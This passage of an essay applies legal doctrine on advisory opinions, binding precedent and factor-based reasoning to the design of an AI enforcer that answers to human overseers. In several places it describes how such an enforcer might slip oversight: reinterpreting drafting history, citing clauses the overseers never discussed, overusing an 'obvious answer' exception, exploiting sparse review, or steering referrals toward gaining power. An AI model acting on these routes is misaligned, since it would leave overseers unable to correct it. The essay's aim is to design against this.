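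The limit in *Comeau* would matter more for an AI enforcer than for a trial judge, because historians willing to testify about 1867 are scarce, whereas an AI system can produce a new reading of its charter's drafting history at any time. Suppose the overseers have advised that members may leave despite training debts. If most trainees then start leaving in the week they qualify, and communities close their schools, the facts have changed and the question should be reconsidered. If the enforcer has merely reread the drafters' notes and now interprets them as more favourable to creditors, it should follow the overseers' advice.

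The other condition is harder to enforce. Charters contain many clauses, and a capable system could nearly always find one that the overseers never discussed. If a Canadian judge relies on such a clause, the losing party can appeal. A cautious charter would let the enforcer raise a new clause by sending the question back to the overseers, and would require it to follow the old answer until they reply.

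### Why advice hardens

The strongest reason governments follow these answers is that the court that gives the advice will usually decide any later case too. Had Ottawa ignored the answer on the Impact Assessment Act, a mining company could have sued and taken its case to the same judges, who would then have had the power to strike the provisions down. Ignoring the advice would have gained the government a few years at most. Lower-court judges have a similar reason to follow the advice, since they could be reversed if they don't.

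Overseers would exert this pressure only if cases reach them. Suppose they stand by an earlier answer 90 per cent of the time, but review only a random 2 per cent of the enforcer's decisions. If the enforcer departs from an earlier answer, the chance of correction is then 1.8 per cent (0.9 × 0.02). It rises to 90 per cent if every affected member can appeal and does. Advice from a standing panel also predicts the next decision better than advice from panels drawn by lot for each question, because a standing panel is more likely to repeat itself.

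Advisory answers are also followed because people rely on them. Rubin quotes Lord Simon, who wrote in 1946 that the Privy Council would seldom depart from a constitutional decision that had been "acted on by governments and subjects". The clearest example is the couples who married before 2004, whom a change of mind would have hurt. Under a charter, a young man might accept two years of training because the overseers have advised that he could leave afterwards with the debt unpaid. Such reliance would arise wherever members can read the answers, and it could build faster than in Canada, since an enforcer may apply one answer to forty people in an afternoon.

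Published reasons make the advice usable in cases that differ from the question asked. The reasons in the Secession Reference supplied the framework for two statutes, while the two-paragraph answer Parliament received in 1876 gave no reasons and addressed only one bill. An AI enforcer could search every reason its overseers had given, so those reasons would have their full effect on how it followed the advice unless the charter withheld them. Without them, the enforcer could hardly apply the guidance sensibly.

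Canadian cabinets follow advisory answers partly because they have to face an opposition and voters if they disregard one. An AI enforcer probably wouldn't have that reason to comply. The Canadian record of compliance is therefore weak evidence for an enforcer whose decisions nobody can appeal, and the behaviour of states towards the International Court of Justice is a better guide.

Where members can appeal and read the answers, a designer should expect the opposite problem, that guidance will become precedent whatever the charter calls it. This may happen even if no one attended the hearing because it seemed unimportant. The Privy Council approved references in 1912 because the answers bound no one. By the time the Supreme Court reviewed the practice in 1998, courts and governments had been following the answers for decades. The Court approved the practice for a different reason, that Canada's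 constitution does not strictly separate judges from the other branches. A charter could limit this drift by providing that an answer to an abstract question lapses after two years unless the overseers confirm it in a real case, with the people it affects present.

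## Rulings that bind all later cases

Canadian courts' answers to reference questions came to be binding through habit, but a charter can make the overseers' rulings binding from the start. Under such a charter, if the overseers let a woman leave despite her training debt, the AI enforcer must also release a man with the same debt. It must do so without a new referral, even if it disagrees with the ruling.

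### The arguments for binding effect

Lawyers call the practice of following past decisions stare decisis, and Schauer's *Precedent* (1987) sets out the usual arguments for it. Waldron's *Stare decisis and the rule of law* (2012) describes two drawbacks. Someone who would have won on the merits may lose because of an older case, and lawyers spend immense effort finding old decisions and arguing about what they mean.

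The most familiar argument for binding rulings is equal treatment. If the woman may leave, it seems unfair to hold a man who owes the same money for the same course. But Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, argues that Aristotle's maxim, "treat like cases alike", is nearly empty without a test of likeness. Suppose the woman has no children and the man would leave two behind. The maxim doesn't settle whether that difference matters. Schauer concludes that a system of precedent often treats unlike cases as alike to serve some other goal.

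Equal treatment is also worth less when the first ruling was wrong. If the overseers had mistakenly held the woman, holding the man too would not help her. The best reply is that the enforcer may be wrong to think the overseers made a mistake. Unless it judges such questions better than they did, departing from their ruling will make treatment unequal without improving results on average.

Predictability matters most to people who must act before any dispute arises. The young man considering two years of training can read the ruling and plan on leaving afterwards. Schauer's 1987 article describes this as a trade-off, because a court that protects such plans must sometimes give a worse answer than it would if it decided the case afresh.

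Developers will eventually replace an AI enforcer's model, and the new model may read "at any time" differently, but a written ruling will still apply. Before then, precedent might seem less necessary than it is for judges, since one system decides every case and a member could describe her situation to a copy of it before she acts. A written ruling helps members only if they can tell what it covers and the overseers don't keep revising it. Darmon and Reed count predictability among the benefits of a court for AI models, but concede that rules which evolve through rulings may vary more in the short term.

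Binding rulings should also reduce the number of referrals, but that may not save the overseers any time. Suppose a case-only order takes them one hour, and a binding ruling takes thirty because they must hear from people it would affect later. The enforcer meets 1,000 gap cases a year. Half of them fall into ten types with fifty cases each, and the other half are all different.

| Policy | Overseers' hours in the first year |
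|---|---|
| Case-only orders for everything | 1,000 |
| Binding rulings for everything | 15,300 |
| Binding rulings for the ten common types, case-only orders for the rest | 800 |

The mixed policy saves even more time in the second year, when the ten common types need no new rulings and only about 500 hours of work remain. The saving depends on the same types of case recurring. Overseers can't always foresee which types will, which is another reason to begin with case-only orders.

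The remaining argument is that precedent limits discretion. In ordinary reasoning by analogy, people choose the comparison they find helpful. But Schauer emphasises in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (2007) that a binding precedent constrains even a decision-maker who disagrees with it. According to the Federalist Society's *"Stare Decisis" and the Separation of Power*, precedent is valuable because it reduces each judge's influence on the direction of the law.

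Binding rulings constrain the enforcer more than the overseers. Lower courts follow precedent because a higher court can reverse them, but Schauer has argued that precedent has rarely had much force in the US Supreme Court, which nobody can reverse. Making rulings binding therefore shifts discretion from the enforcer to the overseers, and a designer should want this only if the overseers deserve more trust.

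### Why the first ruling has to be general

Waldron tries to justify precedent from the rule of law, the ideal that people in authority act under public rules instead of their own preferences. He puts efficiency aside, because it may be a good reason to follow precedent but has little to do with that ideal. His argument starts with the first judge, and it has four parts:

- The first judge must work out, as far as she can, what existing law implies for the case. The overseers should begin with the words "at any time" and not with their sympathy for the woman.
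- She must decide by a general rule. If the overseers release the woman, they must be prepared to say that training debts do not delay anyone's departure.
- Later judges must treat that rule as one the court really used. If they ignored it, they would make the first judge's claim to have followed a rule false.
- Judges should not overturn settled rules lightly, because people need law to stay fairly constant.

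Waldron's argument depends mostly on the second step. He distinguishes it from treating like cases alike because judges share a duty to build general rules together, which requires more than comparing one result with another. He also admits that constancy alone could never justify precedent, because it presupposes that there are precedents to keep.

Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, questions how definite the first judge's guidance has to be. One of her examples is *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), in which a mother saw a car kill her daughter. The California Supreme Court let her claim for the shock, but gave later courts factors to weigh, such as how near she had been, rather than a fixed rule. Justice Burke complained in dissent about the lack of guidance, and in 1989 the same court turned the factors into requirements. Overseers face the same choice. If they list factors,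 the AI enforcer keeps much of the discretion that a binding ruling was supposed to remove. A fixed rule removes that discretion but will give bad results in cases the overseers did not imagine.

Kozel (2012), in *The Rule of Law and the Perils of Precedent*, accepts most of Waldron's argument but adds that precedent can also damage the rule of law. A citizen with a good argument may lose because the court has already decided the question. Judges may also follow an old ruling when they think the constitution means something else, which weakens the constitution as a check on power. Kozel doesn't think judges can weigh these effects reliably in each case, so he would set in advance a "meaningful but measured" presumption that a court's past rulings stand. Under a charter, this presumption would apply to the overseers, because the enforcer has no power to overrule their rulings.

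### How European courts refer questions

The closest legal model for a binding referral is Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A national court that needs to know what EU law means can pause its case and send a question to the Court of Justice. The parties, the member states and the European Commission can submit arguments. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts and decides who wins. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer such questions, while other courts may choose whether to.

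In a 1969 German customs case, the Court of Justice held that its answer binds the court that asked, although that court may ask again if it needs more help. The treaty has no provision on the answer's effect in other cases, so the judges had to work that out themselves.

Rulings that bind all later cases began with *Da Costa* (1963). The Court of Justice was ruling on a Dutch customs tribunal's question, which it had answered seven weeks earlier in another case. The judges held that an existing answer can remove the duty to refer, but that a national court is always free to ask again. They repeated their earlier answer because the tribunal had raised nothing new.

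*ICC v Amministrazione delle finanze* (1981) concerned an EU regulation that required buyers of animal feed to buy surplus milk powder. The Court of Justice had declared the regulation invalid in 1977 at the request of other courts, and an Italian court asked whether that ruling applied in its own case. The Court replied that the declaration was enough reason for any national court to treat the regulation as void. National courts could still ask the Court of Justice about the reasons for the invalidity, its extent or its consequences.

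In *CILFIT* (1982), Italian wool importers disputed a charge for health inspections, and Italy's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice whether it had to refer every question of EU law. The Court replied that a court of last resort need not refer a question if the answer would make no difference to the result, if earlier rulings have settled it, or if the answer leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Before relying on the third exception, the national court must be convinced that judges in other member states and at the Court of Justice would find the answer equally obvious.

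Advocate General Bobek, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed replacing these exceptions in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021). The judges kept them but added that a court of last resort that does not refer a question must explain which exception applies.

An AI enforcer could work under nearly the same rules. It would have to refer gap cases to its overseers, follow their answer, and apply that answer in later cases of the same kind. If a new case raised something the overseers had not considered, the enforcer would have to ask again while still following the first answer. It could therefore object to a ruling but not depart from it.

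The third *CILFIT* exception would need the most care, because a confident enforcer could use it to avoid all referrals. One precaution is to keep the requirement that other judges would agree. In Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen reports advising Anthropic to consider using a panel of diverse AIs with different prompts as evaluators. If such a panel split over whether "at any time" covers debtors, the enforcer could hardly call the answer obvious. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

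Europe's experience also suggests that a duty to refer is hard to enforce. The treaty's rules took effect in 1958, but the Court of Justice first ruled in 2018 that a country's highest court had broken them by failing to refer. France's top administrative court had decided a question about the taxation of dividends by itself. The European Commission had to bring the case because a losing party can't appeal to the Court of Justice. This is another reason to let members under a charter take their own complaints to the overseers.

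References are also slow. In recent years the Court of Justice has taken around sixteen or seventeen months on average to answer. An urgent procedure, available since 2008 and often used when someone is in custody, shortens this to a few months, which would still be a long time for the woman to wait.

### Proposals for courts that would rule on AI

Researchers began applying case law to AI before anyone proposed a court. *Case Repositories* (Feng et al., 2023) starts with real questions that people might ask an AI system in one field, such as law or medicine. Experts identify the facts that should affect the answer, a language model generates variations on the questions, and members of the public judge and improve the resulting cases. The judgments can then serve as precedents. The University of Washington project behind this work gives online therapy as a setting where a word like "harmless"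 is too general to guide a chatbot.

Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, discussed a possible body of "case law" for Claude's constitution in a podcast (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026). Cowen told Anthropic that any such constitution should borrow more from the common law, and that it lacks a good secondary literature.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes a public court to hear cases under an AI constitution that citizens would help write and then ratify, for example by referendum. Anyone who believed that an AI system had violated the constitution could sue. The court's rulings would go into a public repository, and developers of large models would have to train new models on the latest constitution and case law. Abiri calls the scheme a thought experiment and assumes that this kind of training works.

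Darmon and Reed would put the court inside the company. Users would flag a response with a button, and the model could flag its own uncertainty. An AI system would sort the flags and send the judges cases that are new, unclear and important to many users. The judges would choose which cases to take and investigate those themselves, without opposing lawyers, though anyone could send them written arguments.

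The AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes public participation in decisions about AI, has a project called Case Law for AI. The foundation's *Adoption* says the project is meant to connect public deliberation to the training and use of AI systems, but does not specify a court. The foundation's *Frequently asked questions* favour citizens' assemblies and similar panels, in which members of the public study an issue before deciding, so the project's judges would probably be ordinary people.

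| Proposal | Who decides | How cases arrive | Effect of a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Members of the public, with expert help | Researchers collect questions and a model varies them | Can serve as a precedent |
| Abiri | A public court | Plaintiffs sue | Developers train new models on it, and models can cite it |
| Darmon and Reed | By default, perhaps five to seven full-time employees | Users or the model flag responses, and AI sorts the flags | Trains the next model, and current models can consult it |
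| AI & Democracy Foundation | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Darmon and Reed think the court must be inside the company, because its work requires technical knowledge and because rulings change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They would staff it with employees by default, but they leave open whether outsiders, government officials or people elected by users could serve as judges later. They also want models to consult published opinions directly, and an outside panel could write those, which weakens their argument about weights. If the overseers were employees of the enforcer's developer, members would have good reason to doubt their independence in any case that affected the developer's interests.

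Darmon and Reed's intake is more open than a referral system that depends on the enforcer alone, because anyone who uses the model can complain. But a specialised version of the same model would preselect the cases, and it may dismiss complaints that arise from its own blind spots. The judges could guard against this by reading a random sample of the complaints it rejected. Darmon and Reed also suggest counting how many users have raised the same issue. Overseers need that evidence of repetition before they spend thirty hours on a binding ruling.

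### When a ruling reaches every copy at once

A US federal appeals court binds only the courts in its own region. If it adopts a bad rule, judges elsewhere can decline to follow it, and the Supreme Court can compare the results before choosing a rule for the whole country. A ruling that every copy of an AI enforcer consults has no such trial period, because the enforcer can apply it in every community within a minute of the overseers publishing it.

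The speed helps the other members with training debts, who could all leave that afternoon. But the overseers would have no region without the rule for comparison, so they would find it harder to tell whether the rule caused any later change. They could try the rule in some communities first, but then they would treat members in the same situation differently for a while.

Training spreads rulings more slowly. Abiri expects precedents mainly to shape new models, because constantly retraining deployed ones isn't technically or economically possible. If old and new models are in use at the same time, the answer a member gets may depend on which version she reaches. Overseers who want one rule for everyone should therefore issue it as text that all versions must consult, and train models on it later.

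### Whether such rulings amend the charter

Suppose the charter requires two-thirds of all communities to approve an amendment, and five overseers rule, by three votes to two, that training debts may not delay a departure. Writing that rule into the charter would have required the approval of two-thirds of the communities. Critics could fairly say that three people have amended the charter without following the procedure.

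Courts usually say that their rulings only declare what the law already meant. The European Court of Justice takes this view of its answers to referred questions, so in principle they apply from the day the law took effect. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), however, it held that a Belgian flight attendant could rely directly on the treaty's guarantee of equal pay for men and women, and barred most other people from claiming for earlier years. Britain and Ireland had warned that such claims would be expensive. There would have been little reason to protect employers from them if the treaty's meaning had been plain all along.

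A referring court has even rejected an answer on the ground that it went beyond interpretation. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had asked whether the European Central Bank's large-scale purchases of government bonds were lawful, and in 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that they were. In May 2020 the German court refused to follow that answer. It held that the reasoning was so inadequate that the Court of Justice had exceeded the powers the member states had given it. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law.

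The German judges were right to worry that a court could enlarge its own powers if it alone decides how far they extend. But an AI enforcer must not be allowed to ignore rulings that it classes as amendments, because then no ruling would bind it. Members and communities need somewhere to object that a ruling is really an amendment, and the enforcer should follow the ruling until they get an answer.

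#### France sends its doubts to the legislature

Revolutionary France tried to avoid the problem by sending questions to the lawmakers. The revolutionaries distrusted judges because the old royal courts had issued general regulations and obstructed reform. A law of August 1790 forbade courts to make general rules and required them to apply to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting or a new one was needed. Lawyers call this procedure the *référé législatif*.

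A second law that year made some references compulsory. It created the Tribunal de cassation, which could quash a judgment for misapplying the law but could not decide the case itself. If the tribunal quashed two judgments in a dispute and a third court still ruled the same way, the legislature had to settle the meaning of the law by a decree that bound the tribunal.

Under this system, the law could not change without the lawmakers' knowledge, but it worked badly for litigants. Whenever a law was silent or obscure, courts sent them to the legislature, and they had to wait for politicians to answer. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, attacked the practice in 1801. He argued that lawmakers who interpret a law in the middle of a private quarrel are in effect deciding the quarrel. He was less afraid of a cautious judge, whom a higher court could correct, than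 of a power that answered to nobody.

The Civil Code of 1804 ended the optional references. Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can face prosecution for denying justice. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases. Together, the two articles require a judge to fill gaps in the law, but only for the parties to the case.

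Compulsory references lasted longer. In 1807 Napoleon's government took over interpretation from the legislature, and an 1828 law let the third court decide the case while the government prepared a law to settle the point for the future. Neither arrangement gave the top court the last word, so courts could keep disagreeing. In 1837 parliament required the third court to follow the top court, by then called the Cour de cassation, on the point of law.

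Even then the ruling formally bound only in that dispute. But lower courts generally follow the Cour de cassation, and its judges have filled gaps in the code with major, lasting rules despite Article 5's ban on general rulings. In the *Jand'heur* case of 1930, which concerned a girl injured by a lorry, they based a general liability for damage done by objects in a person's keeping on a few words of the code, whose drafters in 1804 could not have foreseen lorries. The ban did stop judges from openly claiming to legislate.

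France's experience is a reason for an AI enforcer not to send every gap case to the assembly that can amend the charter. The woman would have to wait for the assembly, which might meet only once a year, and its members would be voting on her case as much as on a rule. The assembly is better placed to review the overseers' answer after she has left than to decide her case.

#### Chinese replies that become general rules

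In China, a court that is unsure about the law can ask the court above it for instructions, and a difficult question may reach the Supreme People's Court, which sends back a reply called a *pifu*. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2007, these replies are a form of judicial interpretation and have the force of law. A reply to one provincial court about one dispute can therefore bind every court in the country in later cases, although the people in those cases had no part in it.

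The best-known reply concerned Qi Yuling, a young woman from Shandong. In 1990 another student used her name and exam results to take her place at a vocational school. Qi discovered this years later and sued. Shandong's high court asked the Supreme People's Court for guidance, and in 2001 it replied that the other student had violated Qi's constitutional right to education and was liable for the harm. Chinese courts had hardly ever decided a claim on the basis of the constitution, and many lawyers hoped the reply would let citizens bring constitutional claims in general. In December 2008 the Supreme People's Court withdrew the reply, saying only that it was no longer in use.

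Courts had appeared to give the constitution a new role in a few sentences written for one lawsuit, then took that role away in a few words, without needing a vote in the legislature either time. Overseers with the same powers could create a right for every member when ruling on one member's case, and later remove it just as easily.

Chinese law distinguishes interpretation from legislation. Since 2015 the Legislation Law has required judicial interpretations to deal mainly with specific provisions and respect their purpose and original meaning. If a law needs further definition or has to cover new circumstances, the court must turn to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature. The court must also file each interpretation with the committee within 30 days.

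The boundary is hard to see in practice. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court issued a 552-article interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law, which itself had 284 articles. Many of the interpretation's articles fill in details that the law leaves open, but its length makes it difficult for outsiders to check which ones go further.

### Filling a gap and changing a rule

Defenders of binding rulings can reply that a ruling on a gap case settles a question the charter left open, whereas an amendment replaces something the charter had settled. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* describes how each dispute tests one reading of a rule, which then becomes a precedent, until the accumulated readings show what the rule means. On this view, the overseers' ruling on training debts fills in the meaning of "at any time" without taking anything away from it.

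The distinction is sound, and one can often apply it by asking whether the charter was clear on the question before the ruling. It contained no clear answer about debts. A ruling that communities may keep anyone under twenty-five, however, would contradict the charter's promise to "any adult", even if the overseers called it an interpretation.

It works less well for a series of rulings. Suppose the overseers first allow communities to ask for a week's notice, so a departing member can hand over her work. The charter doesn't mention notice, so this fills a gap. A year later they allow a month for members who are hard to replace. Later still, a community with only one surgeon persuades them that twelve months is reasonable for her. Each ruling goes only a little beyond the last, but the surgeon can no longer leave "at any time", and two-thirds of the communities might never have voted for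 that result.

Overseers can catch this drift by comparing each new ruling with the charter's original words as well as with their previous ruling. But they are unlikely to judge their own past decisions strictly, so the charter needs protection that doesn't depend on them.

### Keeping the power to amend where it belongs

One remedy is to have a wider body ratify binding rulings. Oddly, the public in Abiri's scheme ratifies the constitution but has no vote on the rulings, even though developers must use both in training. A charter could make each ruling binding immediately, then give the communities' assembly six months to confirm or reject it. The woman would keep her freedom whatever the assembly decided.

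The designer must also decide what happens if the assembly does nothing. If silence counts as approval, rulings will build up through neglect, but if silence cancels them, the assembly will have to vote on dozens of minor rulings or lose them. A reasonable compromise is to let silence confirm most rulings but cancel any that narrows a member's rights or widens the enforcer's powers. Designers could start from the wording in *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026), which collects laws that establish citizens' assemblies and similar processes, including the clauses that give them binding force.

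European governments have corrected a ruling in roughly this way. In *Barber* (1990), the Court of Justice extended equal pay to certain occupational pensions. It limited claims for earlier periods, but its wording left pension funds unsure how much they owed. The member states attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that excluded benefits earned before the date of the judgment, and the judges applied that limit. The protocol required the agreement of all twelve governments, which suggests that an assembly should be able to reject a ruling more easily than it can amend the charter. Otherwise a minority of communities could keep in force a rule that would never have passed as an amendment.

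With an expiry date, those who want to keep a rule have to act. If every binding ruling lapses after five years unless the assembly writes it into the charter, the overseers can fill gaps quickly without changing the charter permanently. But a ruling should still protect anyone who relied on it before it lapsed. If a ruling lets students leave when they finish a course, a student who starts a two-year course in the ruling's fourth year needs to know that she can still leave at the end.

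The opposite approach delays binding effect. Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine in some civil-law countries under which decisions acquire something like the force of precedent only after a long series of similar ones. A charter could require three matching rulings from separate panels before a ruling binds later cases. If each panel independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong one time in five, three panels that agree are all wrong only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if they had read each other's rulings, or the same slanted summary from the enforcer, because their errors would no longer be independent.

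Finally, the charter can prevent rulings from changing some clauses. Germany's constitution protects a few principles, including human dignity, even from formal amendment. A charter could be less strict and require an amendment, rather than a ruling, to narrow the right to leave or give the AI enforcer a new power. The limit on new powers matters more, because the enforcer chooses many of the cases the overseers see and could keep referring ones in which extra power looks useful.

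Protected clauses can still conflict. If the charter protects both the right to leave and the safety of other members, the overseers must narrow one of them when a member with a dangerous infection asks to leave. They would have to decide her case by an order that binds nobody else, and ask the assembly to write the rule.

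## Deciding whether an earlier ruling covers a new case

Even after the overseers make the woman's ruling binding and the communities' assembly confirms it, people can still disagree about which later cases it covers. The man with the same bill may have young children, or a job that nobody else can do. If the AI enforcer alone decides whether such differences matter, it also decides how tightly the ruling binds it. Researchers who model legal reasoning on computers have written precise tests for whether an earlier ruling covers a new case, and a charter could adopt one.

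### From facts to factors

The tests describe each case by its factors, which are facts that count in favour of one side. CATO, an early program for disputes over trade secrets, had thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). One factor for the plaintiff was that it had taken security measures, and one for the defendant was that people could work out the secret by taking the product apart.

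Suppose the overseers have approved five factors for training debts. Those marked *l* favour leaving now, and those marked *d* favour repayment first:

- *l1*: the community did not disclose the debt before the training began
- *l2*: staying would cause the member hardship
- *d1*: the member signed up for the training as an adult
- *d2*: the community could not collect the debt after the member left
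- *d3*: the departure would leave a job unfilled

The woman's file contains *l1*, *l2*, *d1* and *d2*. The overseers let her leave at once. The reason they give is *l1*, that her community never told her she would owe the money.

### The result model and the reason model

The philosopher John Horty (2025) has developed two models of how a ruling like this constrains later ones. The result model uses only the facts and the outcome. A new case must come out the same way if it is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier case. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) states this as two conditions: the new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the earlier case, and no factor for the loser that the earlier case lacked.

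Let *W* be the winner's factors in the earlier case and *L* the loser's, and let *W′* and *L′* be the same sides' factors in the new case. The new case must have the same outcome if *W* ⊆ *W′* and *L′* ⊆ *L*, where ⊆ means "is contained in".

The reason model also uses the overseers' stated reason, *R*, which may include only some of the winner's factors. The first condition then becomes *R* ⊆ *W′*, and the second stays the same. When the overseers release the woman because of *l1*, they rank *l1* above *d1* and *d2* together. So *l1*, alone or with other factors for leaving, outranks *d1*, *d2* or both.

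*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) holds that precedent constrains new decisions by requiring that they not make a consistent set of rulings inconsistent. A set is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also ranks the second above the first. The paper treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the stated reason consists of all the factors favouring the winning side.

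Three more members now ask to leave, and none of their communities told them about the debt.

| Member | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | *l1*, *l2*, *d1* | Must release | Must release |
| Baker | *l1*, *d1*, *d2* | Open | Must release |
| Teacher | *l1*, *d1*, *d2*, *d3* | Open | Open |

Everything that helped the woman also applies to the carpenter, whose community could still collect the debt after she left, so the carpenter's case is stronger than the woman's. To hold the carpenter, the enforcer would have to rank *d1* above *l1* and *l2* together, which would contradict the ruling in the woman's case under either model.

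The baker would suffer no hardship by staying, so *l2* is absent from his case. Under the result model, the overseers have established only that *l1* and *l2* together outrank *d1* and *d2*. Hardship may have made the difference, so the enforcer is free to decide either way. Under the reason model, the overseers are committed to the view that *l1* alone outranks *d1* and *d2*, so the enforcer must let him go.

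The teacher's departure would leave her pupils without a teacher. Nobody has yet compared *l1* with *d3*, so neither model settles her case. The enforcer could consistently release her, but it could hold her only for a reason that includes *d3*. Holding her for *d1* and *d2* alone would rank them above *l1* and contradict the woman's ruling.

Liu and colleagues allow for such cases by giving their models three possible outputs: a win for one side, a win for the other, or a question mark, which means that either decision would be consistent with past rulings. A charter could require the enforcer to refer a case whenever the output is a question mark. The enforcer would then settle the carpenter's request alone and send the teacher's to the overseers. Under the result model, the enforcer would also have to send the baker's.

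### How far a stated reason extends a ruling

A ruling can cover many more cases if the overseers state a reason for it. The five factors can form 21 combinations with at least one factor on each side. The ruling in the woman's case settles 3 of them under the result model and 6 under the reason model. The number of combinations settled doubles for each factor in the winner's favour that the overseers leave out of their reason. If six factors favour a member and the overseers rest their decision on one of them, the ruling covers 32 times as many combinations as it would without a stated reason.

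This makes short reasons risky. The overseers saw a woman suffering hardship, but by giving *l1* alone as their reason, they also decided the baker's case, which they never saw. If hardship influenced them, they should give both factors as their reason. The ruling would then have the same reach as under the result model, and the baker's case would come to them separately. Overseers who have spent thirty hours on a binding ruling may prefer a broad reason to avoid repeating the work, but they should first consider how they would decide the additional cases it would cover.

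The overseers face a similar choice in the teacher's case. If they make her repay first because of *d3*, they settle 4 more of the 21 combinations. If they do so because of *d1*, *d2* and *d3* together, they settle only hers.

An order without reasons should bind only under the result model, which applies it only to cases at least as strong as the original. An AI enforcer with an agreed list of factors would then not have to guess which features of the first case had mattered, as Judge Young did. The overseers would still have to confirm which factors were present, even if they wrote nothing else.

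The model also affects how the enforcer can distinguish a ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test would let it narrow the woman's ruling to members who have both an undisclosed debt and hardship, because that rule keeps *l1* and still frees her. The enforcer could then hold the baker. Under the stricter reason model, once the factors in the stated reason are present, only a new factor on the other side can justify a different result. A designer who wants the overseers' reasons to bind should write the stricter test into the charter.

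### When two rulings conflict

Suppose another panel of overseers hears a driver's case with *l1*, *d1* and *d3*. It makes him pay first, and gives as its reason that he signed up as an adult (*d1*). The ruling in the woman's case permitted this outcome, because *d3* was new, but it did not permit this reason. The second panel has now ranked *d1* above *l1*, which reverses the first panel's ranking.

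If the rulings already contradict each other, a rule that every decision must leave them consistent would stop the enforcer from deciding anything, since no new decision can remove the contradiction. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, calls that result absurd. She develops an alternative that Horty suggested, under which a decision may not add new contradictions.

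Under her test, the enforcer must still release the carpenter. To hold the carpenter, it would have to rank *d1* above *l1* and *l2* together. The driver's panel never did that, because the driver suffered no hardship, so the enforcer would be adding a new contradiction. The baker's case depends on how *l1* ranks against *d1* and *d2*. The two rulings already conflict on that ranking, so the enforcer may now decide his case either way.

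Canavotto proves that past rulings, however badly they conflict, always permit at least one decision and never require two opposite decisions in the same case. She also shows that a computer can run the test quickly. A direct check compares every possible reason on one side with every possible reason on the other, or about 67 million pairs for CATO's 26 factors. Her shortcut uses the facts and reasons of the past rulings instead. With 500 past rulings for each side, it needs at most 1,500 comparisons.

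Her test lets the enforcer keep working but doesn't determine which panel was right. Courts settle that partly by rank and date. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) formalise the common-law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Using the courts of England and Wales as their example, they first discard decisions by courts with no authority over the deciding court, such as county courts, and then decisions that a court with the necessary power has overruled. They also let a modeller treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the later court may not have had a chance to read the earlier decision.

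If all the overseers have the same rank, conflicting rulings can be ranked only by date. If the later ruling prevailed, the driver's panel could undo part of the woman's ruling through careless wording, perhaps without having read it. It would be safer for the enforcer to refer the conflict to the overseers, and to release the baker in the meantime if the charter's default is that members may leave. The enforcer could also run Canavotto's test on a draft ruling before the overseers publish it. The test would have shown the driver's panel that its reason clashed with the woman's ruling, and that *d3* would have supported the same outcome without a clash.

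### Building a machine's norms case by case

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to design systems that act acceptably, have mostly either written rules by hand, which requires them to foresee every complication, or trained systems on examples. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) cites Canavotto and Horty for the main objection to training, that nobody can tell what norms the system has learned.

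Canavotto and Horty propose to build the norms from decided cases, as common-law courts do. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023), a talk on this approach, describes a body of norms that grows gradually as many people make decisions in response to particular circumstances. The idea draws on Horty's view, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons more than they write rules.

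Canavotto gives a robot childminder as an example of a possible application. The robot could start with a list of factors and no ranking. When a parent decides that a girl with a cold may not go swimming, although she promised a friend that she would, the robot records that a cold outranks a promise. It can then apply that ranking to keep her brother at home without asking. If the brother also has a race that his whole team depends on, the robot has to ask, because nobody has ranked that factor against a cold.

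An AI enforcer could learn how to fill a charter's gaps in the same way, with each ruling settling more of the 21 combinations. Members could read the ranking at every stage and find the ruling that decides their case. They couldn't do this if the overseers' answers had only adjusted a model's weights.

Only the overseers' rulings should enter the ranking. This departs from the common law, where judges who must follow precedent also create it, since each new decision adds to the ranking. If the enforcer's own decisions counted, it could hold a few teachers because of *d3* and then treat the matter as settled.

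Alcaraz and colleagues prefer to estimate a numerical weight for each reason. Their program starts with random weights, keeps those that best reproduce a set of decided cases, and recombines and alters them over 100 rounds. They trained it on 200 artificial cases with known correct answers and tested it on 300 new ones. It chose correctly in roughly 90 per cent of the new cases when there were 50 considerations, and in more than 80 per cent when there were 100.

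Weights can settle cases that a ranking leaves open. If *d3* weighed more than *l1*, the program could decide the teacher's case without a referral. But the program would have inferred that decision from rulings about other people, and the overseers would not have made it themselves.

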